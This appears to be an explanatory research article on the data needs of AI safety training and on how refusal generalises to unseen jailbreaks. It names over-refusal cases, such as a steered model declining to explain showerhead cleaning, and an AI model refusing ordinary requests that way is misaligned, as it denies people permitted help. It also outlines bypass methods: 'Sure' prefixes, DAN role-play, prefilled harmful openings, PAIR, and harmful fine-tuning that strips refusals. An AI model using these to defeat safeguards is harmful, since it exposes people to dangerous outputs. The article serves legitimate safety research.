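# How many harmful examples safety training needs, and how well the resulting defences hold against unseen attacks

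## What counts as a harmful example, and what makes an attack unseen?

Large language models learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, some of which explains how to make weapons, defraud people or break into computers. Safety training is a later stage in which a company or research group teaches the model to decline requests for such help. The trainers show it harmful requests, meaning requests the model should not fulfil under the developer's policy, along with the responses they want. Many developers also run a second model that screens the conversation. Both defences learn from examples, which somebody has to write, collect or generate.

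Published figures for how many harmful examples safety training needs vary enormously. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, made a small model safer with 30 training prompts, while Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a safety corpus of 1.8 million items. The two teams had different tasks and counted different things, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

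### How a model learns to refuse

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning. Trainers pair each prompt with a written answer and adjust the model's internal parameters, its weights, until that answer becomes likely. Safety fine-tuning applies this to harmful requests, usually with refusals as the answers. Trainers normally mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, since a model that saw only refusals could learn to refuse everything. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the mixture as

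$$L = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Each harmful prompt $x_h$ is paired with a refusal $y_r$, and each harmless prompt $x_b$ with an answer $y_a$. The penalty $\ell$ shrinks as the model gives the desired text more probability, and training lowers the total penalty. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of refusing relative to helping.

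Preference optimisation works on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In safety data the preferred answer refuses and the rejected one complies. A popular version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) explain in *Addition by Subtraction*, lowers the following quantity, averaged over all pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{g_c}{g_r}\right)$$

Here $g_c$ is the probability of the preferred ("chosen") answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before training. $g_r$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. If training has doubled the probability of the refusal and halved that of the harmful answer, the bracket equals $\beta \log 4$. The penalty keeps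 falling as $g_c/g_r$ grows.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, so the training data doesn't need to include any. A scoring system rates the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. A refusal need not score highest. OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) penalises unsafe answers by severity and rewards helpfulness, so a partial answer to a borderline request can score well.

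In this kind of training, the model learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so some prompts teach it nothing. For the safety training in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), researchers drew eight answers per prompt and discarded every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. The number of usable examples depended on the model as well as the dataset. One pool of prompts yielded 13,700 when the model reasoned before answering and 6,700 when it did not.

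### Jailbreaks and guard classifiers

A safety-trained model that refuses a plain request may still answer the same request in disguise. A jailbreak is a prompt that supplies the disguise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe it as a transformation: the attacker starts from a base harmful prompt and turns it into another prompt with the same goal, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure", or by putting the text into a computer encoding. Jailbreaks that share one technique, such as role-play or encoding, form an attack style. (Someone who holds a model's weights can also edit the model directly, which is a different problem from getting past it with words.)

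A guard classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels both as safe or unsafe across 14 hazard categories, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 92,000 labelled examples. *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that WildGuard also detects whether an answer is a refusal. A training example for a guard is a piece of text with a label, so nobody has to write an ideal answer. A probe, which does similar work with less computation, is a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text.

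### Attack success rate, over-refusal and the judge

Researchers score a defence mainly by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer or fool a classifier, so lower is safer. Some developers instead publish the share of attempts that fail. The *Olmo 3* report (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, calls this refusal accuracy.

The definition allows very different numbers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes an average over repeated attempts from a count that treats a request as broken if any of N attempts, or any of several attack variants, succeeds. If a request draws a harmful answer with probability $p$ on one try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova and colleagues work out a case where $p$ is 1% and $K$ is 392, which gives 98%. The same defended model would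 therefore have an attack success rate of 1% by the first measure and 98% by the second.

Somebody also has to decide which answers are harmful. With thousands to read, researchers usually hand the job to another language model, the judge. Judges make two kinds of error, and both feed into the measured rate:

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

where $a$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. One system scores 60% and the other 46%. This happens if, say, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from the first system while wrongly flagging 30% of the harmless ones, against 76% and 16% for the second.

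Studies disagree about how accurate automated judges are in practice. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, found that Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was often close to chance when attacks, models and topics varied. Its sample contained only answers that an automated judge had already flagged, which are harder to classify than an ordinary mix. Even with 78% agreement, a difference of two or three points between defences is weak evidence that one is better.

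A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model may refuse to answer "How do I kill a frozen program?" One common test, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds a category for partial refusals. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels harm and refusal separately, since a reply that doesn't refuse may still give the attacker nothing useful.

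### Four things people count as examples

If a team writes 100 distinct harmful requests and puts each into 18 attack styles, it has 1,800 prompts that cover only 100 harms. If none of the original requests concerns poisons, none of the 1,800 prompts does either. A set of 1,800 distinct plain requests would be the same size but would cover far more harms and no attack styles.

The difference also affects testing. If the team set aside a random tenth of its prompts as "unseen", on average about 15 of the 17 other versions of each test request would remain in the training set, along with many prompts in the same style. A good score would mainly show that the model recognises near-copies. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid this by splitting their data by original request, so that no version of a test request enters training.

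This kind of multiplication is common. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' Egida dataset turns 2,949 requests into 61,830 prompts. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) puts 250 harmful requests into seven "wrappers" to get 1,750 prompts. Plain refusals and harmless requests bring its full training set to 5,750 entries, so one could accurately say that the experiment used 250 examples or 5,750.

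Generated variants widen the range further. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that observed as little as one jailbreak per attack strategy, then used a language model to write 1,000 more in the same manner. "One example" there refers to what the defenders had to catch in the wild, while the classifier trained on far more. The 1.8 million prompts of Neuwinger and colleagues grew from 2,500 originals, partly by replacing the dangerous words in a template with other dangerous words. Whether a question about a different drug counts as a new harm or a variant of the old one is a matter of judgement.

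Harmful examples can also be counted in preference pairs, each containing one prompt and two answers. There can be fewer pairs than prompts, because when trainers take the rejected answer from the model's own output, only prompts the model still fails on yield a pair. The training recipe for Olmo 3, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces it, draws 49,965 fine-tuning examples but 12,431 preference pairs from the safety dataset WildJailbreak.

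Sample efficiency, the robustness a method gains per training example, is therefore easy to misstate. If training on the invented set lowers the attack success rate by 36 percentage points, the gain is 2 points per hundred examples when each prompt counts as an example, but 36 points per hundred when each request does.

### The model's starting point

A base model has been trained to predict text, with no dedicated training in refusal. Its trainers have to teach it to behave as an assistant and to decline some requests, often in the same stage. Latif and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, to test the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at successive stages of training. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, the version after supervised fine-tuning to 3.0%, and the finished instruction-following model to 3.9%. The fine-tuning stage used about 2.1 million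 examples on all subjects, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the safety examples.

An already aligned model, at 3 or 4%, has little left to gain on plain requests, and most of the remaining danger lies in jailbreaks. To harden it further, trainers need prompts that still get through, which become rarer as the model improves. In adversarial training, they generate new attacks against the current version of the model, train it on those attacks, and repeat.

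Repair can take far fewer examples than either. Further training on harmless material can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw ASR climb from near zero to as much as 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples. Yet the models' internal signals of harm largely survived, and a few safety examples restored refusal. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved ASR without any training. Latif and colleagues also used their 30 prompts for repair, on a model that reasoning training had made less safe. A small number from such an experiment is very weak evidence of how many examples a base model would need.

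### Degrees of unfamiliarity

Test attacks are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training attacks and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. "Different" covers a range of cases, shown here with invented examples.

| What changes | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Requests about fraud, in role-play | Requests about weapons, in role-play |
| Variant of a known style | Requests in a letter-shifting cipher | Requests in Morse code |
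| Attack style | Requests in ciphers | Requests in role-play |
| Source dataset | Role-play prompts from one team | Role-play prompts from another team |
| Language or format | English chat messages | Zulu messages, or text in a spreadsheet |
| Attacker's behaviour | A fixed collection of attacks | Attacks reworked until this defence fails |

Authors use the same label for different kinds of unseen attack. The out-of-distribution attacks in Peng and colleagues' work are new variants of strategies the defence has already encountered, such as Morse code after other ciphers. Wu and colleagues test 15 attack families absent from training, which is usually a larger departure. Real tests also tend to change several things at once. For example, a benchmark in a new language usually comes from a new team too, so either change could explain a drop in performance.

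Even a change of source dataset can reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems, describes models that succeed by exploiting accidental patterns in how the data was collected. If a guard classifier's harmful examples all came from a hacking forum and its harmless ones all came from homework questions, it could separate the two by slang and punctuation, and it would then fail on a politely worded attack. Attack styles can create the same problem. If only harmful requests appear as role-play, a model can learn to refuse role-play, which is why Wu and colleagues put harmless requests into the same wrappers.

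The last row differs from the others because the attacker responds to the defence, which a fixed test set can't do, however unfamiliar it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) define adaptive attackers as ones who change their strategy to counter a particular defence's design and spend considerable resources doing so. Running a stock attack program against each new model doesn't meet this definition, even if the program tunes its prompts to the model, because nobody has reworked the attack to suit the defence. Wu and colleagues call their tests of this stock kind "model-adaptive", so readers can't tell from the word "adaptive" alone how hard an attacker tried.

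The generalisation gap is the attack success rate (ASR) on unseen attacks minus the ASR on seen ones. Suppose two attack styles each succeed against a model 40% of the time. After its developers train it on the first style only, ASR is 4% on that style and 22% on the other, so the gap is 18 percentage points. Some protection has carried over, since ASR on the unseen style fell by 18 points, half as much as on the seen one. Judging how much carried over requires the rates before training. If the unseen style had started at 24%, the gap would still be 18 points, but almost no protection would have carried over. The gap can also be zero when the defence is weak, for example if both styles still succeed 30% of the time.

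## How few examples teach a model to refuse a plain harmful request?

In 2023, many free chat models had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse any. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many safety examples would change that. They mainly used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, and trained it to follow instructions with 20,000 general examples. They trained other copies on the same 20,000 plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples.

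The safety examples began as questions that hired workers had written to provoke harmful answers from an Anthropic model. The team picked 2,000 of these questions at random and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to turn each into a command and write a safe reply, usually a refusal. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a command to write a step-by-step guide.

Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 hand-checked malicious instructions. Adding 100 examples made its answers less harmful, as scored by another model, and adding 500 to 1,000, or between 2 and 5% of the training set, made them substantially less harmful. General ability barely changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. A larger LLaMA and Falcon 7B, a model from another developer, behaved similarly.

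More safety examples led to over-refusal. The model trained on 2,000 of them responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The researchers suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts that look dangerous. So 2,000 safety examples were too many for this mixture, but they might not be too many for one with more prompts of that kind.

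The wording of the examples also mattered. Models trained on the original questions instead of the commands complied with harmful commands more often. The commands were not disguised, so the models failed to generalise between two plain ways of asking for the same thing.

### Following the count down

Three papers report much smaller numbers. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trained on 100 harmful prompts, *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) on 80 safe answers, and *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) on a single example. Each started with a different kind of model and relied on additional data not included in these counts.

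| Study | Starting model | Safety examples | Other data behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | LLaMA, with no assistant training | 500–1,000 | 20,000 general instructions |
| Li and colleagues | Four chat models with an ASR of 3–5% | 100 | 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts |
| Hashemzadeh and colleagues | Mistral-7B, which answered 17% of harmful requests safely | 80 | Over 10,000 harmful answers per topic |
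| Zhang and colleagues | Chat models that had lost their refusals | 1 | 256 candidate examples |

SafeSteer uses a model's existing ability to refuse as its teaching material. Li and colleagues compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference gives them a "refusal direction", a list of numbers that they add to the activations at one layer. The steered copy of the model, which serves as the teacher, refuses almost everything. One steered model even declined to explain how to clean a showerhead.

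The team then finds which words the steering promotes. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. The team has the teacher respond to harmless prompts, compares its probabilities with the original model's, and keeps the 50 tokens whose probabilities steering most often raises. These include "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".

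Finally, the original model, now the student, writes eight answers to each of the 100 harmful prompts. Training pulls its probabilities for the 50 chosen tokens towards the teacher's by lowering this quantity at each position in the answer:

$$\sum_{v \in S} p_s(v) \log \frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Here $S$ is the set of 50 tokens, and $p_s(v)$ and $p_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to token $v$. The sum includes only these 50 tokens, which limits the side effects on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The method does not require hand-written refusals.

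SafeSteer lowered the average attack success rate across seven sets of harmful requests from 4.6% to 1.5% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Meta's Llama-3-8B. A competing method that trained on a full safety dataset lowered Llama-3-8B's rate to 2.5%. SafeSteer caused little over-refusal. On 805 ordinary prompts, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's replies that contained refusal phrases rose from 1.4% to 2.7%. The models kept their general ability when they always chose the most likely token, but with random sampling the smallest Llama model lost more than four points.

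Hashemzadeh and colleagues started with a far less safe model and began by training on harmful material. For each of up to 18 harm topics, they trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on harmful answers. They then froze the adapters and trained a router to choose among them. For every token and at every layer, the router scores the adapters and blends the top two:

$$h = Wx + \sum_{i \in \text{top 2}} w_i B_i A_i x$$

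In this formula, $x$ is the layer's input, $h$ is its output and $W$ is the original weights. $B_iA_i$ is the change that adapter $i$ makes, and $w_i$ is that adapter's share of the blend. Only the router learns from safe answers, which GPT-4 wrote for four topics. The team wanted informative replies, such as an explanation of the danger with a legal alternative, but GPT-4 refused outright about three quarters of the time, so they had to prompt it repeatedly.

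With 20 safe answers for each of the four topics, 80 in total, the largest version gave safe responses to 82.7% of harmful requests. This rose to 86.5% with 200 answers, 88.8% with 400 and 90.8% with 800. The authors call these gains log-linear because each doubling of the data after the first 80 answers added between two and three percentage points.

The harmful answers did contribute to this. In a smaller version with four adapters trained on harmful answers, the team used 800 safe answers and got 83.5% safe responses on the four training topics. When they trained the adapters on those safe answers instead, they got 73.1%. A router choosing among random, untrained adapters reached 80.5%, but many of its "safe" replies were probably useless text. Its replies scored only 1.1 out of 10 for informativeness, while plain refusals in the same study scored about 5. The 80-answer router doesn't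 have this problem, since its replies averaged 6.8.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether chat models could be repaired after fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers had damaged their ability to refuse. The damage raised the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained the damaged model for ten passes on one exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. ASR fell to zero. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, ASR was 23.6% originally, 98.5% after the damage and 16.4% after the repair, so the repair roughly restored the model's original safety but left most of its original weaknesses. The repair also worked after damage from as many as 1,000 harmful examples. For GPT-4.1, the team used ten repair examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

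The researchers found the single example through a search. They collected 256 harmful requests, generated a refusal for each, and looked for the example that best repaired the damaged model. An inner step trains the damaged model on the selected example. An outer step adjusts the selection so that the repaired model resembles the original model on harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model on ordinary tasks. The search therefore needs a copy of the model from before the damage, and harmful prompts for comparing it with the repaired model.

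The choice of refusal example mattered, as it does when other teams select compact safety datasets. Llama-2-7B had been damaged to the point where its ASR was 95.2%. Any one of three refusals of very general requests lowered that to 0.3% or less. A refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%, though even these poor choices removed most of the damage. Adding more safety examples made the models only slightly safer and worse at the tasks they had been fine-tuned for.

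### Why so few examples can be enough

A model can distinguish harmful from harmless content and still produce harmful content when instructed to. When Bianchi and colleagues asked their LLaMA model trained without safety examples whether it agreed with hateful claims, it gave safe replies. When they told it to write an argument for the same claims, it produced unsafe ones. Safety training only has to make such a model apply the distinction when it receives an instruction, rather than teach it what is wrong with hatred.

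Earlier mechanistic work is consistent with this. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied safety fine-tuning in a controlled setting, using synthetic data generated from grammar rules. They examined how activations for safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters, which parameter changes cause the separation, and how jailbreaks evade it. Because this evidence concerns models after safety fine-tuning, it can't show how much of the distinction existed beforehand. The signals of harm that Guo and colleagues found in models that had stopped refusing have the same limitation.

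*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about models without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. Forcing its replies to begin with "I cannot" lowered the rate to 16.4%, and forcing them to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered it to 2.1%. With the longer opening, the rate for Google's Gemma-7B fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model's weights were changed. Ordinary text contains many refusals, and few are followed by the help that was requested, so a model trained to predict text can finish a refusal once it has started one.

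Safety training seems to exploit this. Qi and colleagues took harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the safety-trained and base versions of a model at each position in the answer:

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The request is $x$, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. $D_k$ is zero when every possible next token has the same probability under both versions, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. For both Llama and Gemma, $D_k$ was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mostly changed how a reply begins. The paper's term for this is shallow safety alignment.

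Their explanation lies in the training data. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, since it would be odd to write a reply that starts explaining how to build a bomb, then stops and refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scoring system rarely has one to penalise. If the main lesson is to begin with *I cannot* when the request is harmful, it isn't surprising that a few examples can teach it.

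In one SafeSteer experiment, Li and colleagues chose their 50 tokens from Llama-3-8B's replies without steering the model. Most of the tokens were line breaks, and training on them raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 1% to 75%. The researchers attribute this to shallow alignment, because the unsteered model had no stable refusal behaviour past the first few tokens for the method to pick up.

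The change to the weights may also be simple. Training adjusts a weight matrix with thousands of rows and columns, but the adjustment can consist of a few patterns added together, and the number of independent patterns is its rank. Zhang and colleagues measured this for the gradient of a safety example, meaning the change to the weights that would most quickly make the refusal more likely. They calculated the share of the gradient that its $k$ strongest patterns account for:

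$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$. Twenty patterns accounted for between 86 and 95%, depending on the model. Some of this is unavoidable, because one example contributes at most one pattern per token to the gradient of a weight matrix, and a short exchange has few tokens. A more convincing test was to change the damaged models along only the strongest patterns. Between 20 and 50 of them were enough to bring refusals back to about their old level. When the team pushed too far along these patterns, the model began to refuse ordinary requests as well.

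The paper also contains a theorem about training time. Under assumptions about the shape of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the quantity that training lowers, the number of steps needed is at most of the order of

$$r \cdot \frac{\ell}{\mu} \cdot \log \frac{\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^*}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $r$ is the effective rank of the loss's curvature, roughly the number of directions in which the loss bends strongly. The constant $\ell$ bounds the curvature, $\mu$ describes how reliably the slope leads downhill, $\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^*$ is how far the loss starts above its minimum, and $\varepsilon$ is how close to the minimum it has to get. The number of weights doesn't appear, which fits the finding that models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. But the theorem covers only how fast a model fits its training example. We have to judge from the measured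 ASR whether a refusal about security checks will carry over to a question about explosives.

### Plain requests are the easy case

Most of these results come from models that had already learned to refuse, so they probably understate how many examples a model needs to learn refusal from scratch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a model with some ability to refuse, so it doesn't suit a base model. Zhang and colleagues restored an ability that earlier training had instilled, and Latif and colleagues also used their 30 prompts to repair a model. Bianchi and colleagues started from a base model and needed hundreds of examples on top of 20,000 general ones.

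Even hundreds of examples may not be enough if the training is set up differently. As a control, Hashemzadeh and colleagues used standard fine-tuning to train Mistral-7B on their 800 safe answers alone. The model gave safe responses to 16% of requests on the four training topics, the same as before fine-tuning. With 8,000 safe answers, it did so for 74%. Bianchi and colleagues made a clear difference with fewer examples, but they mixed theirs into general instruction data and mostly taught refusals, which are simpler than careful, informative replies. The model trained on 800 answers also wrote largely irrelevant text, so it may have lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

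Once a model refuses, the behaviour spreads well across topics. The four-adapter router was trained only on cybercrime, drugs and weapons, economic crime and psychological harm, yet it responded safely to 92% of requests about animal abuse and 90% of those about violence. Zhang and colleagues' single example was enough for a whole benchmark of different harms. A change in the form of a request may be harder to handle than a change in topic, since Bianchi and colleagues' models had trouble with commands after training on questions. That is only one comparison, but jailbreaks change the form of a request far more than turning a question into a command does.

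Few of these experiments tested jailbreaks. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately left them out and expected expert attackers to get through. Li and colleagues mainly measured ASR on collections of undisguised harmful requests, as did Zhang and colleagues. Hashemzadeh and colleagues ran one attack, PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. Against their largest Mistral version, PAIR succeeded on 1% of requests from the HarmBench collection and 25% of those from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that supplied the harmful training answers. For a version built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rates were 20% and 32%.

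The 1% figure is hard to take at face value, because the same model gave safe responses to only 82.5% of HarmBench requests with no attack applied. An attack shouldn't make a model safer, so the two tests probably judged harm by different standards. The PKU-SafeRLHF result, in which attacks succeeded on one request in four, is more believable.

Refusal is easy to bypass for the same reason it is easy to teach, which is that it is shallow. When Qi and colleagues wrote the first few tokens of a harmful answer and had safety-trained models continue it, ASR rose from near zero to over 50%. Jailbreaks that ask for a reply beginning with "Sure" work the same way. Bypassing refusal is even easier for someone who can fine-tune the model. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B's chat version from 1.5% to 87.9%.

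As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the model on replies that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. This made the model more robust to several common attacks, including forced openings. More plain refusals might not have done this, since they all teach the model the same first few words. To find out how many examples a model needs to resist disguised requests, researchers have to include such requests in the training data and vary their number, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did with Egida.

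## How much more data does resistance to jailbreaks take?

Researchers studied a version of this question in image classifiers before chatbots were common. A classifier can label ordinary photographs almost perfectly and still fail when someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to see. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, in one simple mathematical setting, a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy can still be too small for any training method to produce a classifier that withstands such changes.

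### Why an attacker raises the number of examples

Each input in their Gaussian model is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the brightness of $d$ pixels. It belongs to one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, with equal probability, and has the form

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

The list $\theta$ is the pattern that distinguishes the classes, and it is not given to the learner. Each entry of $g$ is independent random noise from a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The entries of $\theta$ are about 1 in size (formally, $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$), while $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, the noise in any single number can therefore be much larger than the pattern.

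One labelled example can still be enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example $x$ by its label $y$ to get the weights $w = yx$, then classifies a new input $x'$ by the sign of the score $\sum_i w_i x'_i$. Each of the input's $d$ numbers contributes slight evidence for the right class, and in the sum this evidence adds up while the noise mostly cancels out. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting classifier is wrong on at most 1% of inputs.

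Now suppose an attacker can change every number by up to $\varepsilon$. The most damaging change pushes each number against the sign of its weight, which moves the score towards the wrong class by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Weights learned from one example are large and mostly noise, and their contributions to this sum can't cancel, so the attacker can move the score a lot.

For example, let $d$ be one million, let each entry of $\theta$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\sigma$ be 15.8, which is half of $d^{1/4}$. After one example, the score for a new input averages one million in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 250,000, so fewer than one input in 10,000 gets the wrong sign. But the weights have an average absolute value of 12.6, so an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ can move the score by about 3.2 million and reverse nearly every answer.

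Robust accuracy takes 16 examples here, compared with one for ordinary accuracy. Averaging the 16 examples cuts the noise in the learner's weights to a quarter, so the attacker can move the score by only about 810,000. The score also varies less, and about 0.2% of attacked inputs end up in the wrong class.

The general rule follows from the same calculation. Averaging $n$ examples leaves noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each weight, and the attacker's gain is roughly $\varepsilon$ times that. To hold the gain constant, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ at the highest noise level the theorem allows. A hundred times as many dimensions require about ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number needed satisfies

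$$\frac{c}{\log d} \le \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}} \le c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The upper bound comes from the averaging method. The lower bound covers every possible learning method: with fewer examples than that, none does much better than guessing against the attacker. Since the theorem doesn't give the constants, it can't tell us whether 16 is the minimum in the example above.

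The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every number is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough for robust accuracy. Photographs seem closer to the harder case. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an adversarially trained network could fit its training images even under attack, but it correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones.

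### Do the extra examples need labels?

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the extra examples don't need labels in the Gaussian model. They used self-training, which first trains an ordinary classifier on a small labelled set. This classifier predicts labels for a large unlabelled set, and a second, robust classifier trains on those predicted labels. The labelled set only has to be large enough for ordinary accuracy. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as the matching guarantee requires labelled ones, but this factor does not grow with $d$.

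The method also worked on photographs. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack from 55.4% to 62.5%. On a dataset of house numbers, true labels for the extra images would have added at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), from the same month, also reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones did. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and instability, meaning answers that change when the input changes slightly. Unlabelled images help because instability can be measured without knowing the right answer.

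Self-training needs much more data when some of it is irrelevant. If only half of the unlabelled inputs are relevant to the task, the method of Carmon and colleagues needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many in total. More data can also lower a robustly trained model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) examines cases where this happens.

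### What changes when the input is a prompt

The theory gives a reason to expect that resisting jailbreaks takes more examples than refusing plain requests, but several of its assumptions don't hold for language. The most important is that the attacker can make only small changes, such as altering each pixel of an image by at most $\varepsilon$, so that a picture of a cat still looks like a cat. A jailbreak can visibly change a request, for example by adding paragraphs of fiction to a single line.

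In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) split a prompt into a concept, the information it asks about, and a query, the wording around it. They assume that an attacker can rewrite the query but must keep the concept, and that safety training leaves the model able to produce harmful answers. From these and other assumptions, they prove that safety training can't prevent all jailbreaks. If the assumptions are right, more training examples can make jailbreaks rarer or harder to find, but no number of examples will eliminate them.

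The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues also applies to a learner with no advance knowledge of the pattern $\theta$, and they point out that a learner with prior information could need fewer examples. Language models have a great deal of prior information. Even before safety training, Llama-2-7B could usually complete a refusal when given its first few words. This should lower the number of examples needed, but the theory can't predict by how much.

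The theorem also assumes independent examples, whereas 20 disguised versions of one request share most of their content. Self-training on chat logs would be awkward because most conversations are harmless, so relevant examples would be scarce, and a first classifier would tend to mislabel the new jailbreaks that matter most. Researchers can get labelled attacks more easily by putting a request they know to be harmful into a jailbreak template.

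### The Egida experiments

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center built their Egida dataset mainly this way. Its 61,830 prompts are based on 2,949 requests, which the team took from nine public datasets and put into 20 attack styles.

The test contained only topics and attack styles that were absent from training. The training prompts covered six broad topics, including cybercrime and hate, in 11 styles. The test prompts covered illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, and health, in nine other styles. One of these was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to act as a system without rules. DAN and one other test style had been the most successful against the original models.

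Some of the test material was still quite close to the training material. The training set included LaTeX and Python versions of ReNeLLM, an attack that nests a request inside another task, and the test set included a teacher version. Similarly, one of the training topics included bioterrorism, while one of the test topics included bioweapons.

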